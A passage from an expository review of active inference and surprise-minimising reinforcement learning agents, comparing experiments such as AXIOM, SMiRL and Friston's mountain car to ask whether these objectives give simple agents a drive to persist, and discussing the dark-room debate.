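| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
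| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM's designers say it did at least as well as the other two agents in every game, although its averages for Cross and Drive are below those of both agents. Its advantage in Gold and Hunt is large.

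Without information gain, AXIOM's average score was higher in eight of the ten games. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, except in Cross and Drive. Information gain helped most clearly in Bounce. The designers explain that it can lead the agent to visit states that are informative but bring negative rewards. The table therefore gives little evidence that seeking information protects an agent from harm.

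### Switching off the reward

To test whether these agents have a drive to persist, one would remove the reward, keep the information gain, and count how often the agents enter states that end an episode. The experiments described above mostly remove the information gain and keep the reward instead.

Tschantz and colleagues ran the nearest test, in a maze without rewards. A simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", explored the maze for 35 episodes and covered considerably more of it than an ant that moved at random. They ran each version only four times, and did not report how long the episodes lasted or whether the ant avoided anything that could end one. The result shows that information gain is enough to make a complex body explore. On the frozen lake, where Sajid and colleagues did record what happened, an agent with curiosity but no preferences went into the hole about half the time.

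AXIOM's scores can't settle the question either, because each run has a fixed budget of 10,000 steps and the published totals count points, not how long the player's character stayed on the screen. The agent's model does include something like death, in a variable for whether an object is present. The designers fixed its probabilities so that a present object disappears with a probability of 0.01 per frame and an absent one never returns. (Another variable allows for objects that reappear after leaving the screen.) But the planner gives presence no value of its own, so the disappearance of the player's character would matter only if it affected the predicted reward or what the agent could learn.

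Curiosity alone would probably not guide AXIOM for long. In the game Explode, information gain fell during training as the model improved.

### When preferences and rewards are equivalent

There is an exact way to turn a reward into a preference distribution. Suppose that each observation $o$ has a reward $r(o)$, and the designer sets

$$P_C(o) = \frac{e^{\beta r(o)}}{Z}.$$

This is a Boltzmann distribution, a form that comes from physics. It is the softmax from pymdp with $\beta r$ in place of C, where $Z$ is the normalising constant and $\beta$ controls how strongly the distribution favours high rewards. If we put this distribution into the second form of expected free energy, the score for one step becomes

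$$G(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{Q(o|\pi)}\big[r(o)\big] + \ln Z - \text{information gain}.$$

As before, the normalising constant cancels when plans of the same length are compared. As $\beta$ grows, the reward term outweighs the information gain. In the limit, the information gain affects only the choice between plans with equal expected rewards.

At ordinary values of $\beta$, the information gain can change the agent's choice even in a world it knows completely. If the agent observes its state directly, the information gain is the entropy of the predicted outcome, so the agent gives some weight to unpredictability. Suppose it can choose between a certain reward of 1 and an equal chance of 1 or 0.5. A reward maximiser takes the certain reward, which is better by 0.25 on average. The uncertain option has an extra $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats of information gain, so the active inference agent prefers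 it unless $\beta$ is above 2.77.

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Maximization Through Discrete Active Inference*, worked out when an agent with Boltzmann preferences acts optimally by the standards of reinforcement learning. They found that the usual scheme, which scores fixed sequences of actions, can produce optimal behavior when planning one step ahead but not further. Another version, sophisticated inference, can do so over any finite horizon. Mazzaglia and colleagues explain that a sophisticated agent evaluates future outcomes using the beliefs it would have by then, and repeats this for each later action.

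The difference matters when an agent will learn something useful while acting. Suppose it can take a guaranteed reward of 0.6, or open a door and see whether a prize worth 1 is on the left or the right. An agent that can react to what it sees will get the prize every time it opens the door. A fixed sequence has to specify left or right before the door opens, so its expected reward is only 0.5. If $\beta$ is very large, the agent that scores fixed sequences takes the 0.6. Planning again after each step doesn't help, because the agent never opens the door.

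Neither the agent of Tschantz and colleagues nor AXIOM meets the conditions for optimality. Both score fixed sequences of actions, and both give substantial weight to information gain while learning their models. The Gaussian preference also differs from reward maximisation because its penalty grows with the square of the shortfall from the highest reward. A reward maximiser would be indifferent between a predicted reward of 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10, but if the highest reward is 10, the Gaussian preference penalises the first by 12.5 nats and the second by 25 nats on average.

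Using a task's reward as the preference does not add a persistence term. If the reward favours staying alive, so does the corresponding Boltzmann distribution. If the reward is the same for every observation, the preferences are flat for any value of $\beta$.

### Do the preferences belong to the agent?

Mazzaglia and colleagues argue that preferences and rewards nonetheless differ in kind. In reinforcement learning, the reward is part of the environment, and every environment must supply its own. In active inference, they say, "rewards" are intrinsic to the agent, which would pursue its preferences in any environment.

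Some deep active inference agents use a task's reward as their preference. If someone moved the reward in the mountain car task to the other hill, the agent built by Tschantz and colleagues would follow it, while Ueltzhöffer's agent would still expect to be at the old goal.

Tschantz and colleagues came close to testing this. They used the same simulated body, a two-legged runner called Half Cheetah, in two tasks. The reward increased with the runner's speed in one task and with how fast it turned over in the other. The same algorithm learned to run in the first and to flip in the second, and did substantially better in both than a standard reinforcement learning agent did after 100 episodes. The agent did not carry a preference for running from one task to the other. Even the centre of its preference distribution came from the environment, because Tschantz and colleagues set it to the highest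 reward in each task. Similarly, AXIOM used one planning procedure for all ten games, and each game's points determined what it tried to do.

A constant preference for high reward can't be what distinguishes active inference, because a reinforcement learning agent has one too. For either agent, a defender could say that the preference stays the same and only the means of satisfying it change, just as a hungry animal eats different things in different places. We also can't predict the agent's behaviour from this preference until we know what the environment rewards.

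Counting the reward function as part of the agent's body is more plausible. An animal's brain receives hunger and pain signals from the rest of the animal, and nobody concludes that hunger belongs to the environment. The foragers' bodies were likewise in the simulator, outside the planning program. This boundary would be natural for a robot with a sensor on its own battery, but it is less natural for a game where the reward depends on what happens to a ball on the screen. Drawing the boundary this way would also make a reinforcement learning agent's rewards intrinsic, which would remove the difference that Mazzaglia and colleagues describe.

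People wrote these agents' preferences, wherever one draws the boundary, and usually more than one person was involved. The task's author decides what earns a reward, and the agent's designer decides how to convert the reward into a preference and how to treat the steps after an episode ends. In the CartPole example, the task's author rewarded survival, but the agent's designer could cancel that incentive without changing the task.

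## Agents that copy their preferences from demonstrations or selected experience

A designer can give an agent a goal by choosing what it experiences while it learns, instead of writing the goal down or using a task's reward. The agent learns to expect similar experiences and acts to bring them about. Agents on the frozen lake learned in a similar way, but from whatever they happened to encounter, and some learned to seek the hole.

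### A car that expects to reach the hilltop

An early example uses the mountain car task, where the car has to back away from the goal before it can climb to it. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, set out to show that an agent could master the task without reward. Their agent is of the older, continuous-time kind and has no C. It models how its position and velocity change, and it acts to reduce the difference between the motion it predicts and the motion it senses. Its model doesn't represent action, so the agent tries to produce whatever motion it expects.

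Friston and colleagues first gave an agent of this kind an arbitrary expectation by using a Lorenz attractor as its model. A Lorenz attractor is a set of equations whose solutions loop chaotically around two centres. The environment had no such dynamics, and an agent that did nothing would have drifted to a standstill. This agent pushed itself around the loops, and stayed on course when an outside force disturbed it. The only benefit of circling was that it matched the agent's predictions.

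The car had to learn its expectation. The designers first specified where they wanted it to be, as a Gaussian distribution centred on the parking place at the top of the hill. They then added an artificial force to the landscape, which depended on the car's position and speed, and adjusted the force until a car without a driver would spend most of its time near the parking place. The force took the car up the opposite slope and then to the top, much as a skilled driver would.

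The agent went through 16 trials in the altered world with its controls switched off. In each trial, a random push knocked the car away from the parking place and the artificial force brought it back. By the end, the agent's estimates of how the car moves roughly matched the values the designers had used to build the force. Friston and colleagues then removed the force, switched on the controls and stopped any further learning. The car backed away from the goal, gathered speed and climbed the hill. It used its engine to stay there, because it would otherwise have slid down the real hill. A simulated wind made little difference.

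The paper states that "it is us that have desired states in mind, not the agent". It acknowledges that the designers could be said to have done all the hard work by building the altered world, but replies that the agent only had to learn a model of its surroundings and never had to work out a policy. This is a fair point about what the agent computes, but the designers still chose the hilltop as the goal.

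They also ran something close to a removal test, by making the agent less and less confident in what it had learned. Confidence here is a precision, the inverse of a variance. A simplified version with one variable shows why it matters. Let $\eta$ be the motion the agent expects, $s$ the motion it senses, and $\Pi_\eta$ and $\Pi_s$ the precisions of each. The agent's belief $\mu$ is a weighted average of the two, and the error left for action to remove is $s-\mu$:

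$$\mu = \frac{\Pi_\eta\,\eta + \Pi_s\,s}{\Pi_\eta+\Pi_s}, \qquad s-\mu = \frac{\Pi_\eta}{\Pi_\eta+\Pi_s}\,(s-\eta).$$

If the expectation and the senses are equally precise, half of the gap between them remains for action to close. If the expectation is only a hundredth as precise as the senses, about 1 percent remains, and the agent believes what it senses. As Friston and colleagues lowered the precision of the expectation, the car first rocked back and forth until it had more momentum than it needed. At lower precision it moved repetitively at the bottom of the valley, and eventually it no longer resisted gravity. Nothing else in the objective sent the car up the hill once the learned expectation was too imprecise to drive action.

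A designer could use the same procedure to teach the car to fail. If the artificial force had drawn the car to the valley floor, the agent would have learned to expect to be there, and a car placed on the hilltop would have driven down. Friston and colleagues did not try this, although the Lorenz agent shows that the learned expectation needn't be useful. They suggest that preventing a behaviour only requires that the agent never learn it. They stopped the learning before the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the car would have kept its taught expectation after long experience of the real hill.

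Friston and Ao (2012) write in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* that an agent doesn't have to learn surprise, because surprise defines the agent. Being out of water is surprising for a fish because of the kind of animal it is. The mountain car had no such nature before training, and its designers could have trained it to find different states surprising.

### Preferences copied from an expert

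In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) learned an agent's preferences from recordings of a competent player. Usually, an agent is given its final goal as the preferred observation at every step, which they call a global preference. In the mountain car task, this penalises the agent for backing away from the goal, even though it has to do so to reach it. They propose learning a local preference instead, a distribution over the next observation that depends on the current one.

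The procedure has two stages. In the first, a neural network learns from 5,000 pairs of consecutive observations by an expert to predict what the expert would see next. This prediction, $\tilde p(o_{t+1}|o_t)$, becomes the agent's preference. In the second stage, the agent acts in the environment and receives a reward at each step, which it calculates itself:

$$r_t = \ln \tilde p(o_{t+1}|o_t) + \ln\frac{q(s_{t+1}|o_{t+1})}{p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}.$$

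The first term is high if the new observation is one that the expert would probably have reached. The second compares the agent's belief about the hidden state after the observation with its prediction before it, and on average it measures information gain. Shin and colleagues show that the expected free energy of an action then obeys a recursion that is familiar from reinforcement learning:

$$G(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[-r_t + \min_{a} G(s_{t+1},a)\big].$$

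Apart from its sign, this formula has the same form as the equation that Q-learning solves, so standard reinforcement learning software can train the agent. *A neural active inference model of perceptual-motor learning* later presented an agent based on the same formula.

Shin and colleagues tested the method on mountain car, CartPole and Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, and averaged the results over 50 runs. With a hand-written global preference instead of a copied one, the agent learned almost nothing in mountain car and learned more slowly in CartPole. They didn't try a global preference in Acrobot, where it was unclear what it should be. These results fit the later grid experiment by Torresan and colleagues, where intermediate goals also helped. Removing information gain made little difference, so nearly all of the agent's performance came from the copied preference.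 In CartPole, the agent learned faster at first without information gain.

The method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which means finding a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. Many rewards usually fit, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every behaviour equally good. Shin and colleagues say their approach avoids this ambiguity. In mountain car and CartPole, it scored better than maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an established method, and needed far fewer episodes. Behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's action in each situation, did about as well as their approach in mountain car and better in CartPole. Shin and colleagues describe their tasks as relatively simple and the learning process as unstable.

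The method removes the ambiguity by settling on one reward, the probability of doing what the expert did, without identifying the expert's goal. The expert backed up the opposite slope only because its engine was weak. With a stronger engine, an agent that preferred to be at the top could drive straight there, but an agent with the copied preference would still favour backing up first.

Copying can change the source of persistence in the same way. Suppose an expert in the "off" example stays in its room only for the sake of cue 1, and another agent learns its own preferences from a recording of what the expert saw. The expert's persistence was instrumental, but the copy avoids "off" because "off" never appears in the recording.

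In CartPole, the preference for survival comes originally from the reward that the task's author wrote. The experts that the agent copied came from a public collection of agents trained on that reward by reinforcement learning.

If the demonstrators had been incompetent, the agent would have learned to prefer their failures. Suppose that, from a certain tilt, they recovered the pole 40 percent of the time and let it fall the other 60 percent. The agent would then prefer the fall by $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ nats. Shin and colleagues used only good experts, so their results don't include such a case.

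An agent given good demonstrations can still learn to drop the pole, because of how its rewards add up. CartPole's observations are continuous, so $\tilde p$ is a density, and its logarithm can be positive or negative. Recording the pole's angle in degrees instead of radians lowers that logarithm by $\ln(180/\pi) = 4.05$ at every step. If this leaves a penalty on every step, the agent has an incentive to end the episode early, because Q-learning normally stops adding rewards when an episode ends. The agents in the experiment learned to balance the pole, so they evidently didn't have this problem, but a change of units could have caused it.

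### Keeping only the rallies

A designer who has no expert to demonstrate a task can let an agent play at random and keep the sequences that happen to succeed. Friston, Heins and colleagues (2024) did this in *From pixels to planning* with a simple version of Pong, in which a paddle returns a ball that bounces around a box. They generated 21,280 frames of random play and kept 1,024, just under 5 percent. Each sequence they kept ran from one hit to another without a miss. They used rewards to select these sequences, not to adjust the model's parameters.

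The agent learned from these frames with what Friston and colleagues call a renormalising generative model, a hierarchy in which each higher-level state stands for a short path through the states below it. At the top level of the Pong model, each state is an "event" four frames long. The model reduced the 256 events in the selected frames to 233 different ones and recorded which event can follow which. Building the model took about 18 seconds on a personal computer.

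The model cannot predict a miss, because none of its events contains one. From most events, it can reach a hit within 16 more. The kept sequences begin and end with hits, so the model can continue play by using the end of one rally as the beginning of the next. The agent predicts what it will see, including where the paddle will be, and chooses the movement that best fulfils the prediction.

The agent can often continue in several ways, so the designers also marked the events that contain hits and gave the agent a prior belief that it would follow a path to one of them. It finds these paths with inductive planning, which in pymdp takes a list of goal states. The agent's preference for hits therefore comes from both the selection of frames and the marking of events.

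The agent never missed the ball in the reported run of 512 frames, even though the designers made its actions slightly random. In a version of Breakout, where the ball also knocks out rows of targets, the agent learned from 2,048 selected frames and occasionally missed. It could recover only because the game put the ball back in play after a miss, and the agent resumed once it recognised an event that led to a hit. Its model contained nothing about misses, so it could not plan around them.

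Friston and colleagues don't report a run on unselected frames or on frames that end in misses. If they had kept some misses but still marked only the hits as goals, the agent would presumably have kept seeking hits and could also have predicted misses. If they had kept only sequences that end in misses and marked those as goals, the agent should have learned to avoid the ball. A control run with all the frames would show how much the selection improved play, since inductive planning might have found the hits without it.

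### Marking goals and costs

In a later study, *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025) did not discard the failures in advance. They built a small arcade game with a ball, a paddle, rows of targets and falling bombs. The agent gets a reward when the ball hits a central target, and a loss when it misses the ball or when a bomb lands on the paddle while the ball isn't there to protect it. The agent sees 108 blocks of the screen and has separate channels for rewards, losses and the position of the paddle.

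Learning has three phases. In the first, the agent watches 10,000 frames of random play and works out which parts of its input vary together. The second phase uses random games of 100 frames that contain at least one reward. The program adds the new states and transitions from each game to the model, then deletes transitions that lead to a loss and states more than 32 transitions before or after any goal. It repeats this until 64 goal states can all be reached from one another, which took about 170 games. At that point the model had over 2,000 states, of which about 350 had no known successor. The program removed these dead ends, then any states that became dead ends as a result, leaving 986 states.

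In the third phase the agent plays for itself, taking the shortest known path to the next goal, and continues to add states. In each of 50 games it got the maximum 11 rewards and no losses. When Friston and colleagues stopped the second phase at 32 connected goals and skipped the third, the agent began to miss the ball after about 200 frames. The marks were the same in both versions, so these failures came from an incomplete model, not a different preference. The game was small and the researchers had designed it themselves, so it is hard to say how well the method would work on other games.

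An agent trained this way encounters failures, because a random game that contains a reward can also contain losses. It learns to avoid losses only because the game labels them as undesirable. Without that label, the program would keep any miss that came on the way to a later target, which can happen because the game puts the ball back near the centre after a miss and play continues. The agent would then miss on purpose whenever that was the quickest route to a reward. If the designers had swapped the two labels, it would have sought losses and avoided targets. The paper doesn't report testing either change.

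Friston and colleagues treat costs as constraints that mark the states an agent of this kind is never found in, while rewards mark the states it keeps returning to. They remark that "there are many more ways of being dead (punished) than alive (rewarded)". But in the game, losing has little effect on the agent beyond the loss itself, so the link between punishment and death comes from the labels.

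#### A rule against dead ends

Removing dead ends looks more like a drive to persist than anything in expected free energy does. It applies whatever the goals are, and it leaves the agent with a model in which it can always continue. Friston and colleagues present their procedure as learning from data alone, but they admit that it has some assumptions built in, including that repeating cycles are more probable than absorbing states. They expect the method would probably never learn chess, because a game ends in checkmate.

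But if the designers marked no state as a goal, the program would delete the whole model under this rule, because no state would lie within 32 transitions of a goal. An agent with flat preferences would then have no model left to plan with, whereas the frozen lake agent could still explore without preferences.

The rule also keeps the agent away from states where a recording ended, even if the agent could have continued from them. Friston and colleagues call a state absorbing if its successor never appeared in the data, and such a state is often just the last one in a 100-frame game. In the usual sense, an absorbing state leads back to itself, as "off" does in the earlier example. If the program kept recording after the agent switched itself off, the data would show "off" following "off", so the state would not count as a dead end. A designer who marked it as a goal could then get an agent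 that switches itself off and stays off. If the recording stopped when the agent switched off, the program would remove "off" as a dead end, and the agent would have no path to it.

### Learning the model and supplying the target separately

In *Supervised structure learning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2023) also let an agent build its own model, but gave it the goal separately. One of the tasks is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player rearranges pieces one move at a time to match a target. The agent learns from a series of observations how the arrangements change. The designers then specify the target arrangement in each trial as a preference over outcomes.

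The model starts small. With each new observation, the program compares a model that explains it using existing states with one that adds a state, and keeps the better one. The comparison includes a prior based on expected free energy, which favours models whose hidden states are more informative about the observations. Preferences can also constrain this choice. If they are flat, only informativeness counts, so the agent can still learn how its world works. The arcade agent could not do this without marked goals.

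"Supervised" in the title refers mainly to the order of the data. Friston and colleagues explain that a model can learn how things change only if it receives observations in the order they occurred. Unlike the selection of Pong frames, this requirement doesn't favour good outcomes over bad ones. A sequence that ends in an unwanted arrangement is as useful as any other, because it teaches the agent where those moves lead. The designer can also change the target without retraining the agent, and can choose an arrangement that came up only once during learning, because the agent's preference for an outcome doesn't depend on how often it has seen it.

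## Surprise-minimising agents that are given no preferences

The mountain car learned to expect the hilltop because its designers had arranged for it to spend time there. An agent can also learn its expectations from whatever happens to it, and be rewarded for staying within them. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) built such agents in *SMiRL* ("surprise minimizing reinforcement learning") to find out whether a motive to preserve order could produce useful behaviour by itself. The method is inspired by the free-energy principle, but its agents are not standard active inference agents. They have no C and no expected free energy, and the basic version doesn't infer hidden states. But nobody tells a SMiRL agent which states are good, so the method offers a fairly direct test of whether avoiding surprise leads to self-preservation.

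### A reward for familiar states

The agent keeps a record of the states it has seen in the current episode and fits a probability distribution to them, which Berseth and colleagues call a density model. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The agent chooses an action. It bases the choice on the current state, the parameters of the density and the number of steps so far.
2. The environment moves to a new state.
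3. The agent receives a reward equal to the log probability of the new state under the density, $r = \ln p_\theta(s)$.
4. The program adds the new state to the record and fits the density again.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm uses the results to adjust the agent's policy (here, a neural network that selects actions) so that the agent earns more reward over a whole episode. The record starts over in each episode, but the policy carries over.

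In Tetris, the density is a separate probability for each of the board's 40 squares, equal to the share of frames so far in which a block occupied that square. Suppose a square has been empty in nine of ten frames. If it is empty again, it contributes $\ln 0.9 = -0.105$ to the reward, and if a block fills it, $\ln 0.1 = -2.303$. After another 90 empty frames, the two figures become $-0.010$ and $-4.605$. A square that has been full half the time contributes $-0.693$ whether it is full or empty. The agent therefore does best if the board always looks much the same, and the formula would reward it equally for keeping a square full or keeping it empty.

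The policy needs the density's parameters because the same board can be familiar in one episode and strange in another. The parameters also let the agent learn to accept a few surprising steps if they lead somewhere it can then make familiar.

The learned density does the work that C does in an active inference agent. If we put it in place of $P_C$ in the second form of expected free energy, SMiRL's reward is the preference score, with the information gain left out. (The frozen lake agents that learned C by counting also came to favour whatever they had seen most, but they were curious as well.)

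### Tetris, Doom and a falling humanoid

Berseth and colleagues tested SMiRL in what they call unstable environments, which keep changing even if the agent does nothing purposeful. They compared it with ICM and RND, two methods that reward an agent for finding novel states, and with an "oracle" that learned from the task's own reward. In Tetris, the oracle lost a point whenever the blocks reached the top. The SMiRL agents never received that penalty, but after 3,000 rounds of training they played about as well as the oracle and no longer died. The ICM and RND agents got worse over time because they built increasingly varied piles instead of clearing rows.

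SMiRL learned to dodge fireballs thrown by enemies in two scenarios from the video game Doom. In three other tasks, it controlled a simulated humanoid that was sliding towards a cliff, standing on a treadmill, or balancing on a pedestal while boxes flew at it. SMiRL reduced the number of falls in all three. At the cliff, it learned to brace itself against the ground, whereas the novelty-seeking agents jumped off.

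Berseth and colleagues measured how unstable an environment is by estimating how varied an agent's states were and comparing this with the variety of a random agent's states. The table gives the difference in entropy for some of their environments. The last three are Atari games.

| Environment | SMiRL | RND |
|---|---:|---:|
| Doom, *DefendTheLine* | −43.1 | −0.3 |
| Tetris | −11.9 | 1.5 |
| Doom, *TakeCover* | −7.3 | −1.2 |
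| Assault | −56.9 | 11.3 |
| River Raid | 5.8 | −5.5 |
| Berzerk | −2.9 | 17.2 |

In Tetris and Doom, random play already produces about as much variety as a novelty-seeking agent can, so an agent can change a great deal by imposing order. In Berzerk, random play produces much less variety than novelty seeking does, so imposing order changes little. For this reason, Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games.

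SMiRL also had trouble where safety required exploration. In a maze called HauntedHouse, enemies pursue the agent, which can escape to a safe room through doors whose locations change each episode. With SMiRL's reward alone, which doesn't encourage curiosity, the agent didn't explore enough to reach the room. When Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting new locations, the agent learned to search for the doors, which meant more surprise early in the episode and much less later. A similar bonus helped the humanoid stay on the treadmill.

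### What happens after a death

SMiRL's reward contains no penalty for dying, so the results depend on what the program does when the agent dies. In an appendix, Berseth and colleagues report that in Doom their agents learned to end the episode as soon as possible, which returned them to a similar starting state. In Tetris, the agents tended to stack pieces quickly in a single tower until the game was over.

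The Tetris result has the same cause as the incentive to die early in the "off" example. The reward is the log of a probability, which is never above zero, so an agent stops losing reward when it ends the episode.

Berseth and colleagues solved the problem by changing the environments. In Doom, they trained the agents in "god mode", in which the player cannot die. The agents' dodging therefore shows that they avoided fireballs, which disturb the picture on the screen, but not that they avoided death. In Tetris, they introduced "soft resets", in which the board empties when the blocks reach the top, but the episode continues and the density keeps its record of earlier boards.

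Even a soft reset doesn't penalise death itself. Suppose an agent has kept a square empty in 90 percent of frames and then lets a block fill it. If the block stays, the square adds 2.303 to the agent's surprise at the next step, but if a reset clears the board, it adds only 0.105. For an agent that usually keeps its board clear, dying is a quick way back to familiar conditions. The agent learns to avoid death because the growing pile that precedes it is surprising.

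A different rule could have made death attractive. Suppose a single light is on half the time while the agent is alive and stays off once it dies. After 20 frames of life, ten lit and ten dark, another 100 frames alive would add about 69 nats of surprise. If the agent dies instead and the program keeps recording, the first dark frame adds 0.693 nats, the same as any frame alive. Each later frame adds less, because dark frames make up more of the record. The 100 dark frames add only about 21 nats, so an agent with SMiRL's reward would learn to die as early as it could.

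Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues later trained surprise-minimising agents that regularly lasted the full 200 steps in Tetris (*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Their program subtracts the running average of the rewards from each reward before the agent learns from it. An ordinary step then earns roughly zero instead of a negative reward, which should remove most of the incentive to end the game early. A routine training adjustment can therefore affect whether such an agent tries to survive.

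The humanoid experiments provide better evidence that the objective itself can favour staying safe. In the main runs, a fall could end the episode early. The density model is a Gaussian for each joint and velocity, and the log of a Gaussian density can be positive. A measurement that stays at its average with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 2.3 nats per step in SMiRL's formula, so the agent could have stayed upright only because longer episodes gave more reward. Berseth and colleagues ruled this out by repeating the training with fixed-length episodes. The agents still fell less often at the cliff and on the pedestal, although the treadmill became hard to learn.

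In those two tasks, the humanoid stayed upright because falling produced more irregular movement than standing. But on a quiet, level floor, it could presumably satisfy the same reward by lying down.

### What counts as familiar

Designers still influence what a SMiRL agent tries to preserve, because they choose what its state includes. Berseth and colleagues point out that adding or removing a type of observation changes how surprised the agent is, and suggest that people could use this to specify tasks. In *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021), SMiRL's reward encourages an agent to keep people's energy use steady from day to day, although their habits have no connection with the agent's own survival.

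A designer can also write the first entries in the record. Berseth and colleagues put pictures of a box pattern and a checkerboard into the Tetris agent's record before play began, and the agent arranged its blocks to match. In another experiment, they started the humanoid's record with eight examples of walking, which helped it learn to walk with fewer falls. The density is then a set of preferences supplied from outside, much like those that other agents copied from experts.

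### Calm environments

Hugessen and colleagues tested surprise minimisation in a maze where nothing moves except the agent. The surprise-minimising agent learned to stand in place, while an agent rewarded for surprise explored and found the exit. In a second world, where butterflies flew around at random, the surprise minimiser caught them because each catch left one fewer thing moving. In the Atari game Freeway, where the player has to cross a busy road, the surprise minimiser scored zero.

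An agent can survive in a harmless maze by standing still, but the foragers would die if they did this, because they have to reach food and water. The surprise minimiser's behaviour in the maze therefore shows only that it will do nothing if nothing disturbs it, not that it fails to preserve itself.

### The dark room

Philosophers raised this problem long before anyone built SMiRL. They objected that if living things act to reduce surprise, they should find a dark, empty room and stay there. In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss the objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

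Thornton, the information theorist, presents a dilemma. Surprise depends on the probabilities an agent assigns to events. If the theory allows any probabilities, one can choose them to fit whatever the agent does, and the claim that it reduces surprise is true by definition. If the probabilities are just the frequencies of the agent's raw sensations, the claim is not true by definition, but it implies that the agent should go to the least stimulating place available. SMiRL in Tetris comes close to the second case, because its density consists of observed frequencies. The agent in the still maze behaved as Thornton predicted.

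Friston replies that surprise is relative to a model of the world, and that an animal's model includes expectations shaped by evolution. He distinguishes the entropy of sensations, $H(s)$, which is low in a dark room, from their average surprise given the agent's model, $H(s|m)$, which may be high there. Suppose a creature's model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and each of ten outdoor scenes a probability of 0.099. Each moment in the dark then has a surprise of 4.6 nats and each moment outside has 2.3, so the creature will leave the room, even though it never knows which outdoor scene will come next. An agent that set its probabilities by counting its own experiences would, after a long stay in the dark, give darkness a probability near 1 and remain.

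Some animals live in caves, and Friston counts them as creatures whose models predict darkness. He accepts that the explanation is partly circular, because agents that stay in dark rooms can exist only if they can survive there. He compares this with natural selection and says the free-energy account is "not a mechanism or magic recipe for life". If so, an engineer can't learn from it how to build a machine that keeps itself running, because natural selection hasn't shaped a new machine's expectations as it has an animal's.

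Other defenders of the theory also rely on expectations that come from outside the calculation. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives aversion to dehydration as an example of a prior belief that natural selection could provide. According to *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, expected free energy solves the problem because a human doesn't expect to spend long periods in the dark, "although a bat might".

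### Does the answer explain anything?

In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), Sun and Firestone argue that Friston's reply explains why the agent leaves the room, but in a way that could explain any behaviour. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't linger in them, one could also say that they dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare this with B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement, in which he said that people who talk to themselves are reinforcing their own behaviour. Noam Chomsky objected that an explanation doesn't explain anything if it would fit any behaviour.

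They also reject the obvious answer that hunger would drive the agent out of the dark. They cite the philosopher Colin Klein, who notes that someone lying in the dark could predict perfectly well that their hunger would get worse and that they would then die. An agent whose only goal was to predict correctly would have no reason to eat.

SMiRL complicates this point a little, because its density ignores the order in which states occur. Suppose its state included an energy gauge that fell by one unit per step. An agent that had learned this rule could predict each reading exactly, but a SMiRL agent would find each new reading unfamiliar, so it would have a reason to eat. It would eat to keep the gauge near its earlier readings, though, even if those were low. If an episode began with the gauge at 2 out of 10, the agent would try to stay close to starvation, because the high reading after a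 full meal would be surprising.

Sun and Firestone raise a further puzzle. When a prediction and the world disagree, an agent can change either one. A thirsty agent that predicts it will drink could find water, but it might be easier to drop the prediction. People on hunger strike do seem to revise this kind of prediction, which counts against the reply that some predictions are unrevisable.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply in *Controlled Optimism* that some predictions about the body have high precision from birth, while others gain it through habit or social learning. Sun and Firestone, answering in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, summarise the defence as a bias towards predicting good outcomes, such as a full stomach. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) rely on curiosity instead in their reply, *Curious Inferences*, and say that an agent that minimises expected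 free energy will take exploratory actions that lead it out of dark rooms. Klein's reply sides with Sun and Firestone and argues that predictive theories have yet to explain motivation satisfactorily.

Both defences correspond to parts of the agents described earlier. A designer writes the optimistic predictions into C, and it isn't hard to stop a machine revising them, since pymdp's learning methods don't change C. Writing them into C also answers the charge of triviality for built agents, because anyone can read C before the agent acts and check whether changing it changes the behaviour. But it supports Sun and Firestone's main point, that the expectations are what explain the behaviour. Seth and colleagues' reply doesn't need special expectations, but it explains only why an agent would leave the room, not why it would go anywhere safe, since curiosity also led the frozen lake agent into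 the hole.

### Choosing between order and novelty

Surprise minimisers fail in calm environments and novelty seekers fail in chaotic ones, so several researchers have tried to combine the two. Hugessen and colleagues describe two earlier attempts. Fickinger and colleagues (2021) set a surprise-minimising player against a surprise-maximising one, and Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave a single agent both sets of skills and alternated between them on a fixed schedule.

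Hugessen and colleagues' own agent, S-Adapt, chooses at the start of each episode whether to seek or avoid surprise. At the end, it compares the entropy $H$ of the states it saw with the entropy $H_{\text{rand}}$ that a random agent would experience, and scores the choice by

$$f = \left|\frac{H - H_{\text{rand}}}{H_{\text{rand}}}\right|.$$

A choice therefore scores well if it makes a large difference in either direction. S-Adapt came to seek surprise in the maze and avoid it in Tetris, and did well in both. The butterfly results show the drawback of this rule. On a large map, where a random agent caught few butterflies, S-Adapt learned to catch more than half. When the large map was crowded with butterflies, a random agent caught many by accident, so S-Adapt left them alone because that made a larger difference. On a small map, catching and avoiding butterflies made about the same difference,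 and S-Adapt ended up avoiding them too. The same rule could lead it to seek danger in a world where random behaviour was usually safe and accidents caused disorder.

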